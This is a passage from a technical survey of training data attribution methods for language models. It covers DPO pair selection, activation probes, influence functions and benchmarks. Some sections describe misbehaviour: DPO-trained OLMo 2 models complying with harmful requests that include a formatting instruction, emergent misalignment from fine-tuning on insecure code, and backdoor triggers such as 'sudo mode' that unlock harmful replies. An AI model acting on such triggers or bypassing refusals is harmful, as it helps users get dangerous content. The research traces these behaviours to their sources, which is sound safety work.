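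The main experiment used about 49,000 training pairs and 12,000 validation pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained each model for one epoch, selected pairs, and then retrained the model for two epochs on those pairs. A separate language model judged the responses. The table shows length-controlled win rates (in percent) against the SFT model on AlpacaEval. The last three columns use selections of the same size.

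| Model | Share kept | All pairs | Random | External reward model | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 78.4 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 64% | 63.9 | 64.1 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 66.2 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 73.5 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

LossDiff-IRM performed best for all five models, and training only on the pairs it rejected lowered Llama-3.1-8B's win rate to 61.2%. Some of that drop may reflect the smaller number of rejected pairs. Zhang and colleagues could also compute the truncated gradient scores for Pythia-410M, and selecting pairs by those scores gave similar results, with a win rate of 86.2%. The selections differed between models and overlapped more within the Pythia family, which supports their view that a pair's value depends on the model as well as the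 data. They tuned the cut-offs, which may favour their method somewhat.

Even with up to 40% of the validation labels reversed, the selected pairs often gave better results than the full dataset. This is weaker evidence for the quality of the scores than it seems, because a method that keeps the middle of a ranking can work well even if the scores don't show which end is harmful. If the cut-offs remove equal shares from both ends, reversing the ranking leaves the selection unchanged.

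### Scoring ties

Moya and colleagues tested the DPO influence formula more directly, in a case simple enough to satisfy its assumptions. They considered adding ties, which are comparisons between equally good responses, to the training data. They scored each candidate tie by how much adding it would reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features.

Their analysis uses log-linear policies, in which $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$ for a fixed list of features $\phi$. The normalising constant cancels in the margin, which is then linear in $\theta$. The problem of negative curvature disappears, and Gauss–Newton equals the full Hessian. As the measurement, they use the average squared contribution of irrelevant features to the margin, before multiplying by $\beta$, which they call the spurious energy $E$. With the sign convention used so far, the influence of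 tie $j$ is

$$\mathcal I_E(j)=-\frac\beta2\tanh\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\nabla_sE^{\top}K_s^{-1}d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the difference between the irrelevant features of the tied responses, and $\nabla_sE$ is the gradient of $E$ with respect to the weights on those features. $K_s$ is the curvature that remains in those weights after the weights on relevant features have readjusted. A negative score means that the tie reduces reliance on irrelevant features, and a positive score means that the tie increases it.

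To check the formula, Moya and colleagues trained policies with 20 features on 1,000 pairs, added one tie at a time and refitted the policy to a precise optimum. For 500 ties in each of five datasets, the formula's predictions had a relative error of 4.2% and the right sign 99.8% of the time. This confirms that the formula works for DPO when training converges, the curvature is exact and the change is small.

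Language models don't meet these conditions, so the practical version makes three approximations. It measures reliance by the average squared margin on 500 separate ties, since the model has no explicit list of irrelevant features. It estimates the Gauss–Newton matrix from 1,000 preference pairs. It sets the damping to 5% of that matrix's largest eigenvalue, so that the damping shrinks with the curvature when $\beta$ is small. Because there are so few pairs, an algebraic identity makes it possible to invert a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix instead of one with a row and column for each of millions of parameters.

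They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with LoRA on two tasks. In the hotel task, price, distance and star rating largely determine which hotel is better, but details such as the building's age usually favor the same hotel. In the emoji task, the safe response is always better and usually contains more blue diamonds. Each task had 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 candidate ties. The table shows averages over three runs. Accuracy is measured on test pairs where the irrelevant features don't predict the better option. The squared margin is measured on a separate set of ties, and a lower value means the model relies less on those features.

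| Ties added | Hotels, accuracy | Hotels, squared margin | Emojis, accuracy | Emojis, squared margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 27.4 | 71.1% | 20.7 |
| 500 random | 85.7% | 5.1 | 77.5% | 5.2 |
| 500 by influence | 93.1% | 1.3 | 79.5% | 3.4 |
| 500 by size of margin | 92.9% | 1.4 | 81.3% | 2.1 |

Both ways of selecting ties beat random selection. When the irrelevant features pointed to the wrong answer, selecting ties by margin instead of at random raised accuracy from 74.6% to 92.1% on hotels and from 59.3% to 68.4% on emojis. A single run with Qwen3-4B also showed gains.

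Influence did no better overall than the size of the margin, which needs no gradients or curvature. Ties are a favourable case for the margin because the two responses differ only in features that the model should ignore, so a large margin reveals the fault that the tie is meant to correct. For an ordinary preference pair, a large margin may be justified. The experiments also don't include influence scores without curvature, so they can't show whether the Gauss–Newton matrix improved the ranking.

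In these tests, Moya and colleagues retrained each model from its original starting point. They also tried continuing training from the checkpoint at which they had computed the scores, which is closer to the small local change that the formula describes. On hotels, with 100 ties selected by margin, continued training gave higher accuracy when irrelevant features pointed the wrong way (67.3% against 55.9%). With all 2,000 ties, it gave lower accuracy (80.2% against 95.3%). The squared margin after continued training stayed above its starting value for every number of ties, even though accuracy improved. An extra epoch on the ordinary pairs may have widened all margins, including those on ties. The influence formula leaves out this effect of longer training.

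## Activation-based attribution as an alternative to gradients

Activation-based attribution needs only a forward pass through the model for each training example, while gradient scores also need a backward pass. As a language model reads a text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, at every token. Some directions in the space of these vectors track properties of the text, such as whether a reply refuses a request. If another direction tracks flattery, we can rank training examples by how closely their activations align with it.

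Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, built such a ranking for DPO. Let $\bar a(x,y)$ be the average activation vector over the tokens of response $y$ to prompt $x$, at one layer of the SFT model from which DPO starts. For a prompt where DPO changed the model's reply from $y_0$ to $y_1$, and for a preference pair with its own prompt $x'$, they compute

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(x,y_1)-\bar a(x,y_0),\qquad v_{\text{pair}}=\bar a(x',y^{+})-\bar a(x',y^{-}).$$

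The pair's score is the cosine between the two vectors. It is high if the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the new reply differs from the old one.

Subtracting the rejected response's activations from the chosen response's suits preference pairs because it removes what the two responses share. Suppose activations have one coordinate for flattery and one for poetry, and a pair has a chosen response at $(3,4)$ and a rejected one at $(1,4)$. The difference is $(2,0)$, which has a cosine of 1 with the flattery direction $(1,0)$. The chosen response alone has a cosine of 0.6 with that direction, because most of its length comes from the poetry coordinate. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that in real models, the activations of chosen and rejected responses mostly overlap but have distinct centres.

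DPO's gradient is also a difference between two responses. It is further related to activations because a linear layer's gradient lies in the span of its input activations, as *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) notes. In the formula for splitting a gradient similarity among tokens, each pair of positions contributes $(a_t\cdot a'_s)(\delta_t\cdot\delta'_s)$. Activation scores keep something like the first factor but drop the second, which depends on which token comes next and how badly the model predicts it. A preference pair that the model has already learned therefore keeps its full score. Averaging over tokens also removes the effect of response length, which does affect DPO's margin.

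### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri tested the method on the OLMo 2 model family. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo 2, released its training data and intermediate checkpoints, so they could repeat the whole DPO stage with modified data. This stage uses 378,341 preference pairs, with responses from a pool of 20 language models. GPT-4o graded the responses to each prompt. The highest-graded response became the chosen response, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected response.

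DPO had an unwanted side effect. The SFT model refuses harmful requests, but the DPO models sometimes comply when the request includes a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The 7-billion-parameter model complied in about 7% of sampled responses, and the 32-billion-parameter model in 25%. Without the formatting instruction, both models almost always refuse.

Xiao and Aranguri credit the discovery to an unsupervised version of their method, which clusters the cosines between many test prompts and many training pairs. The interpretability company Goodfire later published a more cautious account on its website, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. It reports that the behaviour first turned up in prompts of one specific format in a dataset of real conversations, and doesn't claim that clustering alone would find it again. The clusters did reveal other changes that separate measurements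 confirmed, including about six times as much bold text.

To build a probe for the harmful behaviour, they generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 for which only the DPO model complied, and only when the request included the extra instruction. The probe is the average of the 150 behaviour vectors at layer 20. Adding it to the SFT model's activations raised the rate of harmful responses from 0% to 29% on requests with the extra instruction, but had little effect on requests without the instruction. The direction can therefore produce the behaviour, but only retraining can show whether the preference pairs aligned with it taught the model the behaviour.

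They compared the probe with two other rankings. The first came from LESS, using LoRA gradients of the DPO loss instead of next-token gradients. They turned the same 150 prompts into target pairs, with the harmful response labelled as chosen. For the second ranking, GPT-5-mini rated how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one.

For each ranking, they removed the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs (30,000 is 7.9% of the data), or swapped their labels, and reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on 120 prompts from real users, with 100 responses per prompt. Training on the unmodified data gave 7.63%.

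| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

LESS did better than the probe when 3,000 pairs were removed and when 12,000 pairs had their labels swapped. The probe did better at 30,000 pairs for both removal and swapping, and swapping that many labels cut the harmful rate by 78%. The other two comparisons were close.

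The published confidence intervals, at most half a percentage point either way, account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, which seems to be larger. Removing random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, with no consistent trend. If differences of up to 1.5 points can arise by chance, only two of the six comparisons between LESS and the probe are clear. LESS did better when swapping 12,000 labels, and the probe did better when removing 30,000 pairs.

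Swapping labels also has an effect that doesn't depend on the ranking. Swapping 30,000 labels at random lowered the harmful rate to 4.96%, lowered the score on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to 68.5%, and raised the refusal rate on safe prompts from 6.8% to 10.8%. All three changes move the model back towards the SFT model, so random swaps probably undo part of DPO. The probe's result at 30,000 is 3.3 points better than random swapping, and its result at 12,000 is slightly worse. Removing pairs had no clear effect on mathematics or instruction following, though refusals of safe prompts rose a little.

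The probe took 12 hours on an H100 GPU to rank all the pairs and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the toxicity ratings cost $500. These figures don't include finding the 150 prompts, which required generating and grading about 3.2 million responses. Leaving this out doesn't affect the comparison between the probe and LESS, since both used the same prompts, but it favors both over the toxicity ratings, which didn't require the search.

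### Do activations work better at scale?

Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for pairs that are less similar to the target, while similarity between activations captures meaning and stays reliable further down the ranking. Their results fit this explanation. As they removed more pairs, the probe improved steadily, while LESS got worse between 12,000 and 30,000 pairs.

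The swapping results for LESS are hard to reconcile with the removal results. Swapping the labels of 12,000 pairs gave almost the same harmful rate as swapping 30,000. If the extra 18,000 pairs were mostly noise, removing them should also have changed little, but the rate rose from 3.10% to 5.78%. If many of those pairs taught the model to refuse, removing them would have raised the rate, but swapping their labels should have raised it too, by teaching the model to comply.

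Another of their rankings counts against the explanation. It uses the same activations but scores each pair by its highest cosine with any of the 150 behaviour vectors, rather than with their average. Removing the top pairs in this ranking gave harmful rates of 4.98%, 5.86% and 4.52%, with no steady improvement. The averaging may therefore matter more than the use of activations, or LESS's 5.78% may just come from an unlucky training run. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would help distinguish between these possibilities.

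Xiao and Aranguri also used each ranking to find the four source models whose chosen responses were most overrepresented among the top 3,000 pairs. They then removed every pair containing a response from those models. This lowered the harmful rate to 2.33% with the probe and 3.28% with LESS. But the four models found with the probe had supplied about 99,000 chosen responses, compared with only 49,000 for LESS, so using the probe removed far more data. Removing four random models would have been a useful control.

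The experiment covers only one model family and one behaviour, because few developers release the data and checkpoints it requires. The probe may also perform better on this behaviour than it would on others. The top-ranked pairs are mostly harmful requests where the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses, and earlier research found that a single direction in activation space largely controls refusal. Refusals also tend to use stock phrases, but the comparison doesn't include the obvious baseline of searching for pairs in which only the rejected response contains such a phrase.

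### A concept as the query

*Concept Influence* keeps the influence formula but measures the model's activation along a direction instead of the log-probability of a response. For a direction $v$ that represents a trait, such as malice, the measurement is $f_v(\theta)=v\cdot a(x;\theta)$, where $a(x;\theta)$ is the activation vector on a query text $x$. The score estimates how giving a training example more weight would change this measurement, which can change without changing what the model writes. The method takes as long as an ordinary influence function because it needs the same training gradients and curvature.

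The paper derives two faster scores by simplifying the formula. Let $J_x$ and $J_z$ be the derivatives of the activations on the query and on the training example with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, $\nabla f_v=J_x^{\top}v$ and $\nabla L(z)=J_z^{\top}\nabla_aL(z)$, where $\nabla_aL$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations. The simplification has four steps:

1. Replace the curvature with the identity, which gives $-v^{\top}J_xJ_z^{\top}\nabla_aL(z)$.
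2. Replace $J_xJ_z^{\top}$ with the identity too, which leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_aL(z)$.
3. Replace $-\nabla_aL(z)$ with the activations on the target response minus those on the model's own response to the same prompt. This score is Projection Difference.
4. Leave out the model's own response. This score is Vector Filter.

The second step assumes much of what attribution is supposed to find out. The matrix $J_xJ_z^{\top}$ describes how a training step on one text changes the activations on another, and replacing it with the identity assumes that the change carries over completely between any two texts. The third step is a heuristic, because a gradient describes a small change in the activations on one text, while the difference compares two texts. This step still connects the method to preference pairs, since the model's own response takes the place of the rejected one.

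| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Vector Filter | 57 |

The two times for influence functions don't include the time needed to estimate the curvature. Projection Difference is slower than Vector Filter because the model has to generate a response to every training prompt.

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. Each of four datasets mixed equal numbers of good and bad responses. The bad ones contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, ranked the examples, retrained on different parts of the ranking, and had another language model rate from 0 to 100 how malicious the answers were.

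On all four datasets, removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced malice more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training only on top-ranked examples increased malice. With insecure code, the malice score was about 10 after training on these examples, compared with about 1 after training on the full dataset.

The faster scores matched or beat influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as it did for opinions and medical advice. They were much less reliable on the mathematics data, where Vector Filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. We would expect this from scores that assume effects carry over completely between texts. A wrong sum doesn't look malicious, so its activations reveal little about whether training on it will make the model malicious.

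Vector Filter gave the best results on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Training Qwen2-7B on all the data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. These malice scores are all very low on a 100-point scale, so the reduction in data is more impressive than the gain in safety.

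### What a direction leaves out

The probe and the two faster scores rank examples, but they don't estimate what would happen if someone retrained the model without a given example. They include no curvature and no weight for the example, and a cosine also discards the size of the difference. Retraining is the only way to measure how much the top-ranked examples matter.

The probe's pair vectors and the faster scores can come entirely from the model before training. This is useful for screening data in advance, but such scores can't depend on how the training is done. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which LoRA training on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model along a direction associated with misaligned behaviour, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Scores from the original model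 would have been the same in both cases.

All these methods also assume that a behaviour corresponds to roughly one direction. The steering test supports this for compliance in OLMo 2, but a habit such as flattery could involve different directions for different subjects. The average of many behaviour vectors might then match none of them well.

Using activations to shortlist candidates before computing gradients could miss many examples that gradients would rank highly, because the two kinds of ranking agree only weakly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven LoRA-tuned models and five datasets, and tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. When one method used gradients and the other used activations, average accuracy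 never exceeded 65%, where chance is 50%. The study doesn't show which ranking is closer to the truth, and none of its methods used differences between responses.

### Learning a representation from retraining

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AirRep, which addresses the missing link to retraining. AirRep trains a separate encoder to predict the results of actual training runs, instead of using a language model's own activations. The encoder is a small network that turns each text into 384 numbers.

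Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its losses on other examples. For each of these other examples, they trained the encoder to give the higher score to whichever of two subsets led to the lower loss. They used a loss of the Bradley–Terry form, with more weight on comparisons where the recorded losses differ clearly.

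AirRep also replaces the usual sum of scores over a subset. If $s_i$ is the dot product of the encodings of training example $i$ and the query, the score for the subset is

$$\sum_i\alpha_is_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_je^{|s_j|}}.$$

Two examples with scores of 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the subset's score is 1.76 instead of the plain average of 1. The weighting is based on the observation that a few examples usually matter much more than the rest.

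The table shows the LDS on the 0.5-billion-parameter model. LoGra is an influence function that applies K-FAC curvature to compressed gradients. The last column leaves out SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses.

| Method | Average over four datasets | Without SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AirRep | 0.262 | 0.196 |
| LoGra | 0.185 | 0.157 |
| LESS | 0.162 | 0.130 |
| AirRep's encoder before training | 0.077 | 0.013 |
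| The model's own activations | 0.039 | 0.012 |

Similarity between the model's own activations barely predicted the results of retraining, except on SafeRLHF, where the LDS was 0.12. The untrained encoder shows the same pattern. Safety data therefore seem unusually well suited to simple similarity, which is another reason not to expect the OLMo 2 result to hold for every behaviour. However, Sun and colleagues compared single examples, so they did not use the subtraction that helps with preference pairs.

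Much of AirRep's lead over LoGra comes from weighting the examples within each subset. With a plain average instead, AirRep's LDS fell to 0.198. This matters when scoring a single conversation, because there is no subset to weight.

Once trained, AirRep is about 80 times as fast as LoGra. Sun and colleagues estimate that training a new encoder to match a compact version of LoGra saves time overall only after about 475,000 examples, so training one for a few thousand conversations would make little sense. An existing encoder can also work for other models, and AirRep's did about as well as the best gradient methods on models of up to 7 billion parameters. But an encoder that uses only the text gives an example the same score for every model, so it can't explain why one training run produced flattery and another run on the same data didn't.

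*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) instead trains an encoder to predict gradient cosines. This avoids the thousands of training runs, but the encoder also reproduces any errors in the gradient scores. In a search for 66 toxic examples among 10,000, its average precision was 0.646, compared with 0.659 for LESS and 0.404 for the model's own activations. It took about 6 minutes including setup, while LESS took 80. Its accuracy drops sharply on kinds of data that were not in its training set.

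*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own activations to try to simulate retraining. For each of many random subsets of the training data, it learns a small adjustment, computed from the frozen model's activations, that improves the model's predictions on that subset. It then measures how each adjustment changes the loss on a query and looks for a small set of training examples that could explain the changes. In tests on pretraining data, STRIDE had a higher LDS than the strongest rival methods and was more than 12 times as fast. The procedure doesn't retrain any models, although the paper describes the adjustments as fitted to actual retraining. A small adjustment may not reproduce what the model would learn from full training.

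STRIDE also depends on influence being concentrated in a few examples. Its largest test used 1,000 subsets to cover 11.4 million examples, and the supporting calculation assumes that about 50 of those examples matter for a given query. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was much more diffuse in pretrained models. A habit learned from thousands of mildly flattering conversations would also be hard for STRIDE to trace, because the influence would be spread across so many examples.

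## How well the scores predict retraining

Researchers test attribution scores in three main ways and often treat success in one as success in all. The first is to retrain a model on changed data and compare the result with the prediction, as in leave-one-out retraining and the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The second is to plant bad examples, or examples of a known kind, and check whether they rank near the top. The third is to train a new model on the highest-scoring data and measure its performance.

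Suppose 50 near-identical conversations taught a model to flatter. A method that only matches wording could rank all 50 at the top without estimating their effect on the model. Removing any one of them and retraining would change almost nothing, because the other 49 would still teach flattery. A method that correctly predicted these leave-one-out results would therefore score all 50 near zero and miss the source of the flattery. The 50 would also make a poor training set for flattery, since one of them plus 49 different examples would probably teach it better.

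### Noise between training runs

Training a model twice on the same data gives different results if the starting parameters or the order of the data vary. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and studies how removing an example shifts that distribution. In a large dataset, the shift from one example is tiny compared with the spread between runs. The paper argues that leave-one-out retraining is valid but noisy, so a low correlation with it doesn't prove that a method has failed.

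For example, suppose the log-probability of a reply has a standard deviation of 0.1 between training runs, and removing one conversation lowers its average by 0.001. If we average $n$ runs with the conversation and $n$ without it, the difference has a standard error of $0.1\sqrt{2/n}$. Reducing the standard error to 0.0005, half the size of the effect, takes 80,000 runs of each kind.

Removing many examples at once makes the effect easier to see. If a dataset has 5,000 examples with effects of this size, in random directions, the results for random halves will have a standard deviation of about 0.035, which is about a third of the noise in a single run. Even a method that perfectly predicted the average result for every subset would have a correlation of 0.33 with single runs, or 0.75 if the evaluator averaged ten runs per subset. An LDS of 0.3 can therefore be close to the best possible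 value in one experiment and far below it in another.

The LDS also covers only average effects. In a simple regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training example whose removal changed the average prediction modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run.

The scores can also change between runs. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK were inconsistent across random seeds and data orders. *dattri* (2024) trained two small image classifiers with five seeds each and found that the LDS of most methods varied little. Both findings can be true because the LDS adds up many scores and averages over queries, which can hide instability in any single score, so a stable LDS is little help in judging whether one particular conversation matters.

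### How much the approximations cost

Fixing the starting parameters and data order removes most of this noise. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) followed Ilyas and Engstrom's setup for fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They retrained the model 400 times and averaged the LDS over 50 queries.

| Method | Information it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
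| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Final model, full gradients | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Final model, compressed gradients | 0.184 |

As in Ilyas and Engstrom's own tests, the exact first-order estimate was almost perfect, which suggests that the other methods' errors come mainly from their approximations. But the fixed setup again favours MAGIC.

Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned with LoRA on 130 million tokens. They scored each training token by its effect on the loss on a test of biosecurity knowledge. Retraining without the 10% of tokens ranked most influential raised that loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens. This confirms that the scores identified influential tokens, but it doesn't test whether they predicted the size of the effects correctly.

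### A negative result for fine-tuned models

Li and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Findings of EMNLP* in November 2025, concluded that influence functions perform poorly on large language models in most settings. Their main experiments check whether a method finds examples of an expected kind. They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA and compared four methods: gradient similarity, DataInf, LiSSA (which approximates the inverse curvature iteratively) and RepSim, which compares the model's internal activations. There were three tasks:

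- **Harmful data.** They mixed 20 harmful examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. Given a harmful reply, a method should rank the harmful examples first.
- **Class attribution.** Each dataset had 1,000 examples in five or ten classes, such as emotions or types of arithmetic problem. A method should rank examples from the query's own class first.
- **Backdoors.** Some training prompts ended in a trigger phrase, such as "sudo mode", that unlocked harmful replies. A method should find examples with the same trigger as the query.

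The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind for Llama-2, in percent.

| Task | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful data, 20 of 250 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
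| Five backdoor triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

In the second row, picking at random would succeed 8% of the time, so gradient similarity's 0.1% means that it consistently ranked harmless examples higher. Format may be one reason. When the query was a set of instructions for insider trading, DataInf's top example was an answer about recycling paper, and both texts were numbered lists.

RepSim's lead is also smaller than it looks in the table. When 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, its top 20 included only about half of them for Llama-2 and 16% for Mistral.

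Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the failures, the first of which is error in the inverse Hessian. They argue that a LoRA model's Hessian has low rank, so that with damping $\lambda$ its inverse is close to $I/\lambda$ and the method reduces to gradient similarity. Their estimate of the error, $\lVert H\rVert/\lambda^2$, is small compared with $1/\lambda$ only if the largest curvature is far below the damping. Low rank doesn't guarantee this, because training gradients may lie mostly in the few directions that have curvature. They are therefore describing the effect of strong damping, and they illustrate it with random matrices instead of a real model's Hessian.

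However, it does seem to describe their own experiments. LiSSA and gradient similarity gave almost identical results in most settings, so the curvature had little effect. The experiments are therefore better evidence about gradient similarity than about influence functions with accurate curvature.

Their second explanation is that nobody knows when a fine-tuned model has converged. They repeated the tests at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning, and the gradient-based methods stayed poor and unstable while RepSim stayed accurate. SOURCE and MAGIC address the convergence problem by following the training run.

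The third explanation is that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. Li and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved Llama-2's parameters and how much it changed the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Fine-tuning data | Distance moved | Change in success rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Harmful | 0.13 | 90.71 |
| Mixed | 0.11 | 90.24 |

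Distance doesn't predict behaviour here, but an influence score doesn't depend on distance alone. It multiplies the movement by the measurement gradient, so two movements of equal length can have very different scores. The objection applies more strongly to the measurement, because the log-probability of a reply can change without changing what the model writes.

Quirke and colleagues describe an experiment by Jaburi and colleagues that measured behaviour more directly. Another model graded several sampled responses for misaligned behaviour, and the grades were converted into a query gradient using a reinforcement learning loss. Filtering the training data by the resulting scores reduced emergent misalignment about as much as filtering with a specialised harmful-content classifier, and sometimes more.

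The expected examples in Li and colleagues' tests may also not have been the most influential ones. The harmful examples clearly had an effect as a group, since harmful requests succeeded 0.48% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone and 90.48% after fine-tuning on the mixture. That doesn't show that each harmful example had more influence than every harmless one. For the class datasets, Li and colleagues retrained models on the selected examples, and RepSim's selections gave better results on two of the three. This tests data selection, not whether the scores predict the effect of removing an example.

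RepSim may have an advantage in tests that count examples of the same class as correct, because such examples tend to resemble each other. In Sun and colleagues' retraining tests, similarity between a model's own activations predicted the results far worse than an influence function with K-FAC curvature did. Li and colleagues found the opposite order, though with different datasets and models.

Some of the failure therefore probably comes from the approximations and the choice of test. But better settings don't always help. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) varied the layers used to compute influence and found that early and middle attention layers worked best on most tasks. For Llama, however, no choice of layers identified mislabelled examples well enough to beat random removal. Li and colleagues' results remain a good reason to distrust DataInf, LiSSA and gradient similarity,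 the methods that are practical to run on models of this size, but they don't show that a more accurate influence estimate would also fail.

### Removing a property from the training data

*Under the Influence*, from November 2026, used retraining to check which sentences a model had learned from, instead of assuming it. The study concerns the pretraining of small GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical phenomenon or fact, it had three steps:

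1. Split the corpus into sentences that contain the phenomenon or fact and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on everything and another without the first group. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong.
3. Compute influence scores for those questions and count how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences belong to the first group.

On average, sentences with the target property scored higher than the others in most settings. But the share of the top ten sentences that had the property varied widely. In the largest model, it was up to 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 51% for two other phenomena, and at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, the share was at most 35%.

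K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. But BM25, which matches words, perfectly retrieved sentences with reflexive pronouns, probably because the right and wrong test sentences differed only in the pronoun.

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself", because both link a pronoun to "the boy". Such sentences may have real influence, since Dai and colleagues lowered grammatical accuracy by removing only sentences without the phenomenon. *Under the Influence* didn't retrain without its top-ranked sentences, so we can't tell which were indirect evidence and which were errors.

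The results for facts are harder to defend. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both. Many others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The study attributes the fragments to dividing each score by the gradient's norm, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

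Isolating facts was also difficult. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, and only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in the other met the condition in step 2. The study used one random seed, so some of the differences between the two models may have come from training noise.

### Comparing methods across tasks

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on tasks that attribution is used for, because an LDS requires hundreds of training runs and doesn't show whether a method is useful for a particular purpose. The benchmark covers pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The table shows results for 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The first column is the average score on three benchmarks after fine-tuning on selected data. The next two measure how well a method finds unsafe examples when fewer than 100 are mixed with 10,000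 safe ones, where 1 is perfect and random ranking would give less than 0.01. The last column is the share of a fact's supporting examples that a method ranks in the top 50.

| Method | Data selection | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, with refusals added | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.8 | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 60.7 | – | – | 0.313 |
| Activation similarity | 62.1 | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
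| Gradient cosine | 60.6 | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 61.2 | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |

On average, neither gradient method selected better training data than chance. Activation similarity found almost every unsafe example, but it did much worse when the safe data also included refusals of harmful requests, which resemble unsafe examples in subject and style. Someone searching for the causes of harmful behaviour could therefore delete examples that make a model safer. The task was still possible with the refusals included, since WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect harmful content, scored 0.817 with them and 0.827 without them.

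In their test on facts, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training texts with related wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, to make simple word matching less useful. They report that attribution methods consistently beat the baselines. Their results support this for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, but on the 8B model gradient cosine only tied with activation similarity, and LESS did worse.

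Retraining without the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made the models safer. Removing the top-ranked examples for a fact also changed the models' answers, so in both tasks the high-scoring examples had some causal effect on the models' behavior.

In a November 2026 study, Schoenegger and Roth found little agreement between gradient and activation methods, and surprising disagreement among gradient methods. The average rank correlation between gradient similarity and an influence function with curvature was negligible, yet the scores from one could predict fairly well which of two examples the other would rank higher.

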